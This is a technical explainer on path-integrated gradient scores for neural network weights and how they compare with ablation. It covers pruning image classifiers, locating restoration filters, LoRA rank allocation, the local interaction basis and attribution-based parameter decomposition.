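The required accuracy also affects the choice. Ablation has no step error, and running it on a smaller sample of the data saves compute if a rough answer is enough. The shared path needs enough steps for the shares to stop changing. If that takes 500 steps, the path takes as much compute as ablation at 1,500 components instead of 150.

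A shortlist can miss important components, because a component can have a share of zero even when ablating it alone does harm, like the larger weight in the min(w₁, w₂) network. Ablating a random sample of the low-scoring components too is therefore a useful check. If some of them matter, the scores are not a safe basis for deciding what to remove.

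## How well do path-integrated scores work for pruning and for locating filters?

In several experiments, scores that add up gradients along a path worked better than simpler scores for choosing neurons to delete or finding important filters. But few of these experiments separate the benefit of the path from that of other parts of the score. Most also test only how well the scores rank the weights, which is easier than predicting the size of a loss change.

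### Pruning neurons in image classifiers

Yvinec and colleagues introduced a path-based pruning score in *SInGE*. To score a neuron, they repeatedly shrink its incoming weight vector W by a factor μ, so that it becomes μW, μ²W, μ³W and so on. At each stage they multiply the length of the shrunken vector by the length of the gradient of the network's output F with respect to it. The score is the sum of these products:

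score = Σₛ ‖μˢW‖ × ‖∇F(μˢW)‖.

They delete the neuron with the lowest score, then recompute the other scores, because removing one neuron changes the gradients for the rest.

The steps get shorter as the neuron shrinks. With μ = 0.95, the value used for the smaller of the two datasets, 90 steps leave 1% of the original weights. The uneven spacing does little harm because the score multiplies each gradient by ‖μˢW‖, and the step from μˢW to μˢ⁺¹W has length (1 − μ)‖μˢW‖, so each gradient is weighted in proportion to its step. Up to a constant factor, the score is a left Riemann sum for the length of W times the average length of the gradient along the path.

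The score lacks completeness because it multiplies the lengths of the weights and the gradient. An attribution uses their inner product, which can be positive, negative or zero. If W is (3, 4) and the gradient is (4, −3), the inner product is zero, so shrinking the neuron slightly leaves the output unchanged, but the product of the lengths is 25. Increases and decreases at different points on the path also add up instead of cancelling.

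The absolute value of an inner product is at most the product of the two vectors' lengths. For a network with one output and a path with fine steps, (1 − μ) times the score is therefore an upper limit on how much the output changes when the neuron is removed. A low score is good evidence that removing the neuron changes the output little, but a high score is only weak evidence that the change is large. Because a large change in the output may raise or lower the loss, the score can rank neurons but doesn't estimate how removing one affects the loss.

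In the formula, each neuron has its own path, so deleting the neuron and measuring the loss would take less computation than integrating along the path. Yvinec and colleagues did not include the measured change in loss among the scores they compared.

### What the pruning results show

The main comparison uses ResNet-56, an image classifier with 852,000 parameters, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Before pruning, the classifier's accuracy was 93.46%.

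| Score | 75% of parameters removed | 85% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the weights | 42.35% | 19.13% | 10.00% |
| Length of the gradient | 77.68% | 28.31% | 10.00% |
| Weights times gradient | 92.36% | 90.28% | 10.00% |
| Gradient, summed along the path | 93.01% | 91.90% | 77.20% |
| Weights times gradient, summed along the path | 93.23% | 92.80% | 85.38% |

With 85% of the parameters removed, accuracy is 64 points higher with the full path score than with the gradient alone. Random guessing gives 10%. Most of the gap disappears if we multiply the single gradient by the length of the weights, which takes no extra gradients. Computing this product along the path instead of at one point adds 2.5 points, which is the fair measure of what the path contributes.

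The gap at 90% looks far more impressive, but it may come from fine-tuning, which is further training that helps the pruned network recover. *SInGE* labels all the accuracies above as results without fine-tuning. However, its comparison of fine-tuning schedules lists the same 77.2% and 85.38% as accuracies after 1,000 steps of fine-tuning, the first with fine-tuning after all the pruning and the second with fine-tuning between pruning steps. At least one of these descriptions must be wrong. If the networks were fine-tuned, the table may compare them with networks that were not.

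The 92.80% at 85% removed doesn't reappear in this way. It is still slightly odd, because the comparison of schedules gives only 92.59% even after 1,000 steps of fine-tuning at the end, which should help, but the difference is within the reported variation between runs. The results at 75% and 85% are therefore reasonable evidence that the path slightly improves the ranking. The 90% result is too uncertain to use.

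Yvinec and colleagues provide more direct evidence that a single gradient misses something. They plotted the length of the gradient for five random neurons in each of two layers while shrinking each neuron to zero. The length rose significantly for at least four of the ten, so a neuron could look unimportant at its trained weights and become influential as it shrank. The plot doesn't show the gradient's direction, so it doesn't show that the output changed faster too.

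Results on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, all include fine-tuning. Removing 51% of the parameters of the classifier ResNet-50 lowered its accuracy only from 76.15% to 76.05%. When Yvinec and colleagues deleted individual weights instead of neurons, their network reached 75.12% accuracy with 80% of the weights removed. Three of the four competing methods did better, at 76.00% to 76.15%. Because these networks were fine-tuned for 5,000 to 50,000 steps, their accuracies reflect the whole pruning procedure more than the score.

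### Which filters remove blur and which remove noise?

Xie and colleagues used a path in parameter space to find out how a single network handles different image defects. Their networks enlarge photographs that may also be blurry or noisy. A filter here is a small grid of weights that connects one channel of a layer to one channel of the next.

The FAIG method compares two trained networks. The baseline can enlarge clean images but can't remove blur or noise, and the target is the same network after fine-tuning on all three tasks. FAIG evaluates the gradient of the squared restoration error at 100 points on the line between the two networks' parameters.

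A filter with a large attribution on blurry images might matter for every image. To find the filters specific to blur, the method takes the size of each filter's attribution on blurry images and subtracts its size on noisy versions of the same images. Without this subtraction, disabling the top deblurring filters also destroyed the network's ability to remove noise. The scores after subtraction are useful for sorting filters but no longer add up to a loss change.

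To test the ranking, they reset the top 1% of filters to their baseline values and left the others alone. They then measured how much the output changed, using the mean squared change in the image's edges. Xie, Wang and colleagues, in *Supplementary File for Finding Discriminative Filters for Specific Degradations in Blind Super-Resolution*, repeated the test on a simpler nine-layer network. The values below are in thousandths:

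| How they chose the 1% of filters | Main network, blur | Main network, noise | Nine-layer network, blur | Nine-layer network, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAIG | 6.68 | 6.62 | 6.42 | 1.78 |
| Integrated gradients over the input image | 4.31 | 4.22 | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Largest change in the weights | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| At random | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

FAIG also came first when 5% of the filters were reset and when a second set of photographs was used, so it ranked first in all 16 comparisons. It clearly finds influential filters. The results don't show that integrating along the path is the reason, because none of the other methods multiplies each weight's displacement by a single gradient at the target network. The largest-change score uses the displacement but no gradient. The input version uses many gradients, but it varies the image, not the weights.

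A single gradient might not do poorly here, because FAIG takes absolute values for each image separately, which keeps the gradients of different images from canceling. Only an experiment could settle whether 100 points do better than one.

Xie and colleagues also tested whether the filters' positions matter. They started again from the baseline and trained only 1% of its filters to remove blur. They measured results by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic measure of how closely an image matches the original, where 10 decibels more means a tenth of the squared error. Training the filters FAIG had located gave 28.05 decibels, compared with 27.03 for random filters and 29.20 for training the whole network.

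The other two scores did worse than random choice in this test, with 26.47 decibels for the input version and 26.76 for the largest change. Both had easily beaten random choice when the filters were reset. So filters that are very damaging to disable are not always the best ones to train.

The ranking also depends on the baseline at the other end of the path. When Xie and colleagues recomputed the scores with all-zero and randomly initialized baselines, resetting the filters they found had less effect than resetting those found with the fine-tuning baseline. But they reset the filters to the fine-tuning baseline's values in every case, so only the paths to that baseline ended at the weights they inserted. When they inserted zeros or random values instead, the images had severe brightness errors.

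### Teaching a network new restoration tasks

*All in One Image Restoration for Unknown Degradations Using Adaptive Discriminative Filters* (2023) uses FAIG to decide where to add a small number of parameters, usually 1–5% of the network, for each type of defect.

Feng and colleagues use a similar approach, called RwF, to teach a network one restoration task after another without losing the earlier ones. They first train the whole network on the new task for 1,000 iterations. They then average the loss gradient over 8 small batches of images and 50 points on the path between this network and a baseline trained only to reproduce its input. They select the highest-scoring layers, then filters within those layers, and add some dissimilar filters for variety. Finally, they reset all other weights to their earlier values and update only the selected filters during the main training.

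After learning to remove rain, haze and snow and to brighten dark photographs, the network had an average PSNR of 29.28 decibels and needed 0.17 million extra parameters. The main comparison was with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a compact update for each layer. LoRA averaged 27.64 decibels with 0.26 million extra parameters and 29.14 decibels with 1.73 million. Ordinary sequential training averaged only 14.24 decibels because the network forgot the earlier tasks.

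These results come from a system with many parts, so Feng and colleagues also removed the parts one at a time. On a three-task test with a different network, the full method scored 35.57 decibels. Skipping layer selection lowered the score to 35.32, and skipping filter selection lowered it to 35.18. LoRA with the same number of parameters scored 34.64. Selecting filters therefore helps, but no variant replaces the 50-point average with a single gradient, so we can't tell how much averaging along the path contributes.

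Their most direct test resets filters to the baseline, as Xie and colleagues did. Each pair of numbers gives the PSNR after resetting located filters and after resetting the same number of random ones:

| Filters reset | Removing haze | Removing snow | Brightening |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.52 | 27.85 | 20.23 |
| 0.1% | 23.15 / 26.95 | 26.34 / 27.75 | 19.29 / 20.76 |
| 1% | 16.10 / 18.79 | 20.19 / 23.73 | 13.16 / 18.01 |
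| All located filters (2–3%) | 15.48 / 18.74 | 19.00 / 20.72 | 8.72 / 15.47 |
| Unrestored image | 15.55 | 18.94 | 9.72 |

Resetting all the located filters makes the output about as bad as the unprocessed image. For haze, the drop of 12 decibels means about 16 times the squared error. But resetting random filters also causes large drops: 8.8 decibels for haze, and 7.1 for snow, compared with 8.9 for the located snow filters. Much of the damage therefore comes from resetting so many filters at once, and the difference between located and random filters is clearest when we reset only a few.

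Random resets sometimes helped. Resetting a random 0.5% of the filters improved the brightening result from 20.23 to 21.83 decibels, so some of the learned changes hurt performance on the test images.

Random choice is also a weak baseline, and it came last in every reset test by Xie and colleagues. A comparison with a single-gradient score would have taken little extra computation. The 50-point path takes 400 gradient computations, and a single-gradient score on the same 8 batches would take 8.

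### Language models

Cui and colleagues use path-integrated scores to decide how much capacity LoRA should have in each part of a language model. LoRA's update to a weight matrix is a product of two thin matrices, and its rank is the number of independent directions it can use. Training starts with a rank of 32 for every matrix. The method then removes the lowest-scoring directions until the average rank is 16.

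With the full method, a model with half a billion parameters averaged 58.31% accuracy over two benchmarks, one of reading comprehension and one of school mathematics. Removing the path from the score lowered this to 57.82%, and using 4 candidate points instead of 20 lowered it to 57.93%. Each figure is based on the median of five runs, but the comparison doesn't include the spread between runs, so differences of half a point or less may be little more than noise.

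The score in these tests is also a poor approximation of the integral. To save computation, the method samples one of the 19 interior points on the path for each batch and combines its gradient with those at the two ends. The published formula does not scale up the sampled gradient to represent all 19 points, so the two ends get half the total weight instead of the twentieth they get in the ordinary trapezoid rule with 20 intervals. If the gradient were constant along the path, the formula would return a tenth of the correct value.

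Averaging over more batches can't correct this, although Cui and colleagues state an error bound that implies it would. Giving extra weight to the ends of the path could change the ranking, whereas multiplying every score by a tenth would not. The method can still choose useful directions, so a ranking may need little accuracy.

A single gradient can be enough to choose weights in a language model. When Shapira and colleagues looked for the weights responsible for deferential answers, they computed two first-order scores for each weight. One predicted how much removing the weight would suppress those answers, and the other predicted how strongly it would affect abilities they wanted to keep. They excluded weights that scored high on the second, then zeroed the remaining weights that scored highest on the first, all at once. This worked, but they didn't test whether path-integrated scores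 would have selected better weights.

*Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) uses integrated gradients for pruning, but its path runs from a baseline input to the actual input while the weights stay fixed.

### Checking weight scores by zeroing the weights

Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, tested path-integrated weight scores against real ablations in a transformer with about 416 million parameters. They trained it to predict the next step in simple proofs written in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.

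Sheng and Fu's path runs over activations, although the scores belong to weights. For each proof, they found a second prompt that required a different answer and moved the network's activations from those of the second prompt to those of the first in 20 steps. A weight's score is its value, times the difference in the activation entering it, times the average gradient of the loss at the other end of the connection. The difference in activation is fixed in advance and may not match how the activation moves along the path, so they do not assume completeness.

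They ranked the weights by the size of their scores, zeroed the top 10,000 and measured the loss on the same 64 examples they had used for scoring. For comparison, they zeroed 10,000 randomly chosen nonzero weights from the same matrices. They did this for nine types of proof and two versions of the network, one dense and one with three quarters of its weights fixed at zero.

Zeroing the top-ranked weights raised the loss more than the random controls did in 16 of the 18 cases, but the size of the increase varied widely. In the dense network, the largest increase was 1.21 per token, but the increase was below 0.002 for four of the nine proof types. Those four still count as successes because the random controls changed the loss even less, so a success doesn't mean that the top-ranked weights have much effect on the loss.

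The loss fell in the other two cases, which both involved the same type of proof. The larger fall was 0.031 per token, in the dense network. Sheng and Fu point out that a ranking by absolute value can mix weights whose removal raises the loss with weights whose removal lowers it. The ranking alone couldn't have predicted such a fall, though a signed sum might have.

### Does a good ranking mean accurate loss estimates?

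Suppose ablating four weights one at a time would raise the loss by 0.01, 0.02, 1 and 2. Two methods predict these effects:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True loss effect | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1 | 2 |
| Method A | 10 | 20 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Method B | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1 | 2 |

Method A ranks the weights perfectly, but every estimate is a thousand times too large. Method B gets the first two in the wrong order, but its largest error is 0.01. If we use either method to delete two weights, we delete the same two and get the same network. So we can't use the accuracy of a pruned network to judge which method estimates the loss better.

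Interactions between weights weaken the evidence further. Xie et al. and Feng et al. computed attributions along a path that moves all the weights together, but then reset only a small fraction of the filters. Even exact shares don't predict the result of that reset, as the redundant pair min(1, w₁ + w₂) showed. The large effects of resetting the top 1% of filters suggest that high shares often go with important filters in these networks, but they don't show that those filters' shares add up to the measured effect.

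Even exact individual effects can also lead to bad pruning choices. Neither weight in the redundant pair matters on its own, so ranking by individual effects would put both first for deletion, although deleting both does harm. *SInGE* reduces this risk by recomputing the scores after each deletion, and part of a pruning method's success may come from such precautions.

Testing only the highest-scoring weights can't reveal important weights that the score has missed. A proper test of loss estimates would ablate a random sample of components from the whole range of scores, one at a time, and compare each measured loss change with its prediction. Repeating this with a single-gradient score on the same data would show whether following the path made the predictions more accurate.

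## Does the local interaction basis integrate over weights or over activations?

The local interaction basis integrates over activations. Its integral runs from zero to the actual values of one layer's activations, and it attributes the next layer's features, rather than the loss, to those activations. In a simple layer, however, shrinking the activations has the same effect as shrinking the weights, so the results are also attributions for weights.

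Bushnaq and colleagues developed the local interaction basis (LIB) to find which parts of adjacent layers interact. LIB looks for new axes for each layer's activations so that each feature, meaning the activation along one of these axes, affects as few features in the next layer as possible.

### Choosing the axes

The method starts at the last layer and works backward, because each layer's axes depend on the next layer's. It rotates the activations twice.

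The first rotation aligns the basis with the principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. The method also subtracts the mean activation, drops directions with almost no variation, and rescales the others to a variance of 1.

The second rotation uses the Jacobian J, which contains the derivatives of the next layer's features with respect to the current layer's directions. The method averages JᵀJ over the dataset and takes the eigenvectors as the new axes. These axes are also the right singular vectors of all the Jacobians stacked into one matrix. Directions with an eigenvalue close to zero have almost no effect on the next layer, so the method drops them too. It then scales each remaining direction by its singular value, so that features with more influence get larger values. The last layer has no next layer, so it gets only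 centering and the first rotation.

Principal components alone would keep any direction along which the activations vary a lot, even if it has no effect on later layers. The second step removes such directions.

This design comes from parameter space, even though LIB works with activations. In their companion paper on degeneracy, Bushnaq and colleagues start from the curvature of the behavioral loss. Each weight's derivative is again the product of the activation entering it and a derivative passed back from the output. If the activations are always zero along some direction, the weights applied to that direction can change without affecting the behavioral loss. Directions that don't affect the output likewise produce zero curvature.

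To get separate matrices for activations and derivatives, the local interaction basis (LIB) paper assumes that the two vary independently over the data and that layers don't interact, which it calls strong assumptions. It also proves that LIB connects each feature to at most one feature in the next layer when the network has no nonlinearities, but this guarantee doesn't extend to real networks.

### What the integral divides up

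Let f(x) be a layer's features on input x, and let F be the function that computes the next layer's features from them. The attribution of feature j to next-layer feature i is

Aᵢⱼ(x) = fⱼ(x) × ∫₀¹ ∂Fᵢ/∂zⱼ(αf(x)) dα.

Here z stands for the features along the path, and α runs from 0 to 1. Each input has its own path, which ends at that input's features.

LIB treats biases as weights on an extra activation that always equals 1, and it shrinks this constant along with the other activations. The next layer's features are therefore zero when the input is zero, so by completeness the attributions to feature i add up to its value. This total does not measure how the loss would change, because that depends on what later layers do with the feature.

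### Shrinking the weights instead

In a layer σ(Wf), where σ acts on each neuron separately and W includes the biases, neuron i's weighted sum is pᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼfⱼ. Multiplying either f or W by α changes this sum to αpᵢ.

The attributions match as well. On the activation path, we multiply fⱼ by the derivative with respect to fⱼ, which is Wᵢⱼσ′(αpᵢ). On the weight path, we multiply Wᵢⱼ by the derivative with respect to Wᵢⱼ, which is fⱼσ′(αpᵢ). In both cases the result is

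Aᵢⱼ = Wᵢⱼ fⱼ ∫₀¹ σ′(αpᵢ) dα.

The attribution of input j to neuron i therefore equals the attribution of the single weight Wᵢⱼ when the whole matrix is scaled up from zero. An ablation path scales the matrix down to zero, so its attributions have the opposite sign. A single weight path also covers every activation path, because scaling W scales the weighted sums for all inputs.

LIB features usually mix several neurons, so a feature corresponds to a parameter component instead of a single weight. This component is a rank-one matrix, the part of W that acts on the feature. If the method drops no directions, these components add up to W.

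We could also apply the equivalence to the loss by keeping the later layers fixed and integrating the loss gradient over one layer's activations. For a given input, each activation's attribution would then equal the sum of the attributions of all the weights that multiply it. LIB doesn't do this, because its target is the next layer rather than the loss.

The equivalence fails in three common situations:

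- **Skip connections.** Transformers add a layer's input to its output. Suppose the output is f + ReLU(wf), with f = 2 and w = 1. Shrinking f to zero removes the whole output of 4, but shrinking w removes only 2.
- **Attention.** An attention layer multiplies its input by three matrices to get queries, keys and values. It compares queries with keys to decide how much of each value to pass on. Halving the input halves both queries and keys, so their products fall to a quarter, whereas halving only the value matrix doesn't change these products. Shrinking all three matrices together does reproduce the activation path, but each feature's attribution then covers weights in all three.
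- **Several layers.** In two ReLU layers without biases, halving the input halves the output, but halving both weight matrices reduces the output to a quarter. The activation path corresponds to shrinking only the first matrix, so the second gets no attribution instead of an equal share.

LIB's attributions therefore can't stand in for shares on a path that ablates weights throughout the network.

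### Why one gradient is enough for ReLU

LIB usually doesn't need to compute the integral numerically. For a ReLU neuron, ReLU(αp) = α × ReLU(p) when α is positive. The slope is therefore the same along the whole path, so one gradient at the actual activations gives the exact attribution.

This works only because the biases shrink too. Take a neuron with weights 2 and −1, inputs 3 and 2, and a bias of −1, so its output is 3. If everything shrinks together, the attributions are 6 and −2 for the inputs and −1 for the bias, which add up to 3. If the bias stays fixed, the neuron switches on only when α reaches 0.25, so the inputs get 4.5 and −1.5. A single gradient still gives them 6 and −2, which add up to 4 instead of 3.

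Bushnaq and colleagues describe the shortcut as valid for functions that act on each neuron separately. This is too broad, because a sigmoid acts on each neuron separately but its slope changes along the path. They also use the shortcut for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU common in language models, because they found it a good approximation in practice.

We can check the error for GELU directly. GELU(p) is p times Φ(p), the probability that a standard normal variable is below p. The correct attribution is Wᵢⱼfⱼ times Φ(pᵢ), while the shortcut multiplies Wᵢⱼfⱼ by the slope of GELU at pᵢ:

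| Weighted sum p | Correct multiplier | Multiplier from one gradient |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.01 |

The shortcut is accurate for large positive sums but can be very inaccurate near zero, where it may even get the sign wrong. How much this matters depends on how often a network's weighted sums are near zero.

The shortcut also doesn't work for estimating effects on the loss. Even with ReLUs, the loss is usually a curved function of the layer's output, and the gradient of the behavioral loss is zero at the trained weights.

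### Averaging over the dataset

We can't tell from a single input which features a network reuses. If we point one axis along that input's activation vector, that axis gets all the attribution. Every input would then have its own "feature", as a co-author explained in the comments on *Interpretability*. The local interaction basis therefore needs an average over many inputs.

Averaging signed contributions over inputs can hide strong interactions. Suppose feature a contributes 3 to a next-layer feature on one input and −3 on another, while feature b contributes −2 and 2. The next-layer feature equals 1 on the first input and −1 on the second. Both average contributions are zero, although both features matter on each input.

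LIB uses the root mean square instead:

Eᵢⱼ = √(average of Aᵢⱼ(x)² over the dataset).

This gives 3 for a and 2 for b. These add up to 5, but the root mean square of the next-layer feature is only 1, so the averages lack completeness. *Interpretability* acknowledges this, but considered the averages workable because, with good axes, it had found no case in which the method missed an obviously important interaction. The paper also tried attributing a measure of a feature's size over the whole dataset, but positive and negative contributions could cancel there too.

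Like absolute values, the averages also lose the sign of each attribution, so they can only rank connections by strength.

### Can we remove the connections with small attributions?

The values Eᵢⱼ become the edges of a graph that connects features in adjacent layers. Bushnaq and colleagues tested the graph by removing edges. To cut the connection from feature j to feature i, they computed the next layer with feature j set to zero and kept only the value of feature i. They took the other next-layer features from an ordinary run, then ran the rest of the network. They removed the smallest edges first and searched for the most they could remove without exceeding a limit on the damage.

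If this leaves only a few edges, the attributions have separated important connections from unimportant ones reasonably well. If many edges remain, we can't tell whether the network needs them or whether a few important connections had small attributions and stopped the removal early. The test also removes many edges together, so it doesn't measure the effect of cutting each one alone.

They compared LIB with principal components on four kinds of network:

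| Network | Limit on the damage | Does LIB need fewer edges than principal components? |
|---|---|---|
| Modular addition (five trained networks) | Accuracy stays above 99.9% | Across attention, in all five; across the neuron layer, in three |
| CIFAR-10 (five trained networks) | Accuracy stays within 0.1 points | Yes, between all layers in all five |
| TinyStories-1M | Loss rises by less than 0.1 | Yes, across all attention and neuron layers |
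| GPT-2 small | Loss rises by less than 0.1 | In some early attention layers and most neuron layers, with noisy results |

The modular-addition networks were one-layer transformers that learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Such networks typically represent numbers as waves with a few frequencies. In one of the five networks, LIB needed 133 edges across attention and 82 across the neuron layer. An earlier version of LIB, which aligned each layer with the network's final layer instead of the next one, needed 131 and 82.

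LIB was better at leaving out irrelevant features. Among the first 25 features in the middle layer of each network, Bushnaq and colleagues counted those that had incoming connections but no outgoing ones. They found 14 with principal components and 3 with LIB. However, LIB features were not clearly easier to interpret. In four of the five networks, the two methods had about the same number of leading features that mostly followed a single frequency.

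The CIFAR-10 networks had two hidden layers of 60 neurons and classified 46.6% to 48.4% of the photographs correctly. Keeping 25 edges between each pair of layers preserved this accuracy, although two 60-neuron layers have 3,600 possible connections. LIB also found a single direction in each layer that distinguished animals from vehicles. The direction in the final layer did this almost as well as the whole network, scoring 0.932 compared with 0.946 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With principal components, the distinction was spread over several directions.

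To test this interpretation, they set the feature to its average value for the correct category, animal or vehicle. Accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. Some of the improvement probably came from giving the network information about the true label, but the result does show that the network used this feature to tell the two categories apart.

### The negative result on language models

LIB did not make the language models understandable. In GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers and 85 million parameters by the paper's count, the first four features in the sixth block mostly tracked a word's position in the text. Bushnaq and colleagues could not find clear meanings for most of the others they examined. Feature 109 responded most strongly to "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card, but this did not explain its weaker responses. The graph also had no clear modules (groups of features that interact mainly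 with each other).

They could remove 80% to 95% of the connections in GPT-2 small with either set of axes. This is less sparse than it sounds, because removing 90% of the possible connections between two layers with 768 features each still leaves about 59,000. The limit on the loss increase was also generous, since they considered an increase of 0.1 relatively large.

More data might have helped LIB on GPT-2 small. The second rotation used 500 text sequences for that model and 50,000 for TinyStories-1M, a much smaller model trained on simple stories, where LIB did better. The researchers did not repeat the GPT-2 test with more data because even raising the removable share from about 80% to 90% would not have been good enough for their purposes.

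Poor gradient estimates are another possible explanation. A reader commenting on Bushnaq and colleagues' post announcing the work asked whether saturated softmaxes had blocked the gradients. The reply was that evaluating gradients along the whole path had given qualitatively similar results. This makes the single-gradient shortcut an unlikely cause, though the reply included no numbers.

The axes themselves are more likely to be the problem. A layer with 768 activations has at most 768 independent axes, but a network may represent more features than that by giving them overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. No rotation can then give every feature its own axis. Bushnaq and colleagues assumed that superposition doesn't happen, partly to start with the simplest theory, and concluded that this assumption was probably wrong for language models.

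### From activations to weights

In January 2025, four of LIB's authors and Lee Sharkey published a method that splits up the weights instead. The new method addressed several of the same problems as LIB but wasn't simply a continuation of it. Braun and colleagues credit Sharkey, who had not worked on LIB, with the idea of looking for sparsely used directions in parameter space.

One problem with working in activation space was the limited number of axes. A layer has far more weights than neurons, so parameter space has room for many more components. Another problem was that a method can find meaningful features and still leave them densely connected. A parameter component already contains the weights that carry out its computation, so researchers don't have to find the connections separately.

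Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* argues more generally for moving away from activations, because studying each layer's activations in isolation may reveal patterns that the network's computations don't use. LIB's second rotation was meant to avoid this by taking the next layer into account, and in the small networks it removed some irrelevant directions.

Braun and colleagues were still interested in weights that can change without affecting the output, but they examined them separately for each input, whereas LIB used a single set of axes for the whole dataset. A weight direction that stores one fact may matter only for inputs that require that fact.

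## Why did parameter decomposition propose path integration and then sample ablations instead?

Braun and colleagues suggested integrated gradients because their method scored components with a single gradient, which can miss important ones. They reported no test of the idea, and their next method trained on randomly ablated networks instead. An integral along one line can't establish that components can be removed in any combination without changing the output, which a decomposition requires.

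### How attribution-based decomposition works

Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD) starts with random vectors in parameter space and trains them to become the parameter components of an existing network. Training has three goals:

- The components add up to the trained weights.
- On any one input, a few components are enough to reproduce the network's output.
- Each component is simple, meaning that its weight matrices have low rank and that it involves few layers.

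For example, a network may store the fact that the sky is blue in weights spread across several layers. If one component contains all those weights, removing it should change the output on inputs that require the fact but not on other inputs.

Without the third goal, a single component containing the whole network would meet the other two goals perfectly but explain nothing, as Lee Sharkey told Filan (2025) in *41*, a podcast episode about APD.

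The three goals come from the idea that the best description of a network is the shortest. Listing attributions for 100 components at 8 bits each takes 800 bits. If only three components matter on an input, we can list just those three. Each takes 8 bits for its attribution and about 6.6 bits to identify the component, so the list takes about 44 bits.

In each training step, APD scores every component on every input in a batch. It then runs the inputs through a network rebuilt from only the highest-scoring components and adjusts those components to bring the outputs closer to the original ones. The scores therefore determine which components learn from which inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues point out in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* that if the scores are wrong, APD trains the wrong components to produce those outputs.

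### What the attribution estimates

APD's attribution of component P_c on input x is

A_c(x) = √[ (1/D) Σₒ (∇fₒ(x; θ₀) · P_c)² ].

Here fₒ is one of the network's D outputs, and ∇fₒ is its gradient with respect to the weights. Each inner product estimates, to first order and up to sign, how much that output changes when we remove P_c. The formula takes the root mean square of these estimates over the outputs.

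Braun and colleagues call this a first-order approximation, which is correct for the outputs. For the behavioral loss, it is a second-order one. On a single input, with the squared distance averaged over the outputs, that loss is

B(θ) = (1/D) Σₒ [fₒ(x; θ) − fₒ(x; θ₀)]².

Its gradient is zero at θ₀. Differentiating twice gives one term that contains the second derivatives of fₒ, but this term is multiplied by fₒ(x; θ) − fₒ(x; θ₀), so it vanishes at θ₀. The remaining term is the Hessian

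H = (2/D) Σₒ ∇fₒ ∇fₒᵀ.

Removing P_c moves the weights by −P_c, so the second-order estimate of the loss effect is

½ P_cᵀHP_c = (1/D) Σₒ (∇fₒ · P_c)² = A_c(x)².

The squared attribution therefore equals the quadratic estimate of the behavioral loss from removing the component, so APD can use gradients at the trained weights even though the gradient of the behavioral loss itself is zero there.

APD also inherits the errors of the quadratic estimate. In the earlier softmax example, ablating a weight of 7 lowered a probability by 0.499, but the first-order estimate was 0.006. Squaring both makes the estimated effect on the loss about 6,000 times too small. APD could easily leave a component like this off its shortlist, even though the network depends on it.

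Besides integrated gradients, Braun and colleagues name another possible remedy for saturation: masks that the method learns for each component on each input.

### Was the gradient to blame for APD's fragility?

Braun and colleagues suggest that inaccurate attributions are one reason APD is so sensitive to its settings. They tested APD on small networks whose correct components they knew, or thought they knew.

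One of these networks compresses five input features into two hidden dimensions and then reconstructs them. Each feature has its own column in the weight matrix, so each component should match one column. APD found almost exactly the right directions, but the columns it learned were about 11% too short. Training was very brittle and worked only after the researchers computed the attributions from the sum of the learned components instead of from the original network, a change that did not help on other networks.

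Another network computes 100 simple functions with 50 neurons. APD found a component for each function, but the results depended on how many components it could use per input. With an average of 1.28, APD spread some functions over several components, while with an average of 1, more components handled two functions each. On a hand-coded network that computes four trigonometric functions, small changes in the settings led to very different results, and the paper shows a successful run picked by hand from many.

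A saturated softmax can't explain these problems, because none of the networks contains a softmax. Other evidence also suggests that the gradients weren't the cause. Earlier in the project, the researchers had tried scoring components by ablating them one at a time, mostly on the hand-coded network, and had noticed little difference. On a two-layer network, the trade-off between split and merged functions almost completely disappeared when components were limited to rank one in each layer, a change unrelated to attributions.

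The gradients are not accurate in these networks either. The network that compresses five features uses the same weights to compress and to reconstruct, so each component acts twice. Suppose a feature's column has length 1, the feature has value 1 and there is no bias. Shrinking the component to a fraction s of its size gives an output of s², so removing it lowers the output from 1 to 0. The slope at s = 1 is 2, so the gradient predicts a change of 2 instead of 1. This error is acceptable for APD, which uses only the ranking of the scores, because doubling every score leaves the ranking unchanged.

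Saturation was therefore mainly a concern for the transformers that APD had not yet reached.

### What integrated gradients would have added

The remedy's effect depends on the path. On a separate path from θ₀ to θ₀ − P_c, integrating the slope of each output gives its exact change. If we put these changes into APD's formula in place of the inner products, we get

A_c(x)² = B(θ₀ − P_c).

This is the true change in loss from ablating the component alone, and in the softmax example it would correct the estimate from 0.006 to 0.499. But running the ablated network gives the same result with far less computation, so if APD needs individual effects, it should ablate the components directly.

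The obvious shared path shrinks all the components to zero, so the shares it assigns them add up to the change in output from switching off the whole network. But APD has to determine whether a component matters while the others are still on.

Suppose, for example, that a network outputs w₂ · ReLU(1 − w₁), with w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1. The 1 inside the ReLU is a bias, which stays fixed because APD doesn't decompose biases. The neuron is off, so ablating w₂ alone doesn't change the output, while ablating w₁ alone raises it from 0 to 1. On the shared path, however, the neuron switches on once both weights have shrunk below half of their trained values. Integrating along this path attributes an output change of 0.25 to w₁ and −0.25 to w₂. APD's formula ignores signs, so it would give the two weights equal scores.

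We could instead use a path that shrinks only the inactive components, but we would first need to know which ones those are, and we compute the attributions to find that out. The path could still serve as a weak check on a guess about which components are inactive.

### Every partial ablation has to be harmless

Braun and colleagues think a decomposition must do more than preserve the output when all inactive components are removed at once. Suppose we train 99 specialist networks, each for one task that the original network can do, and use their weights as components. The hundredth component is the original network's weights minus the sum of the other 99. The components then add up to the original network's weights, and on every input one specialist alone gives the right answer. But the specialists may have nothing to do with how the original network works.

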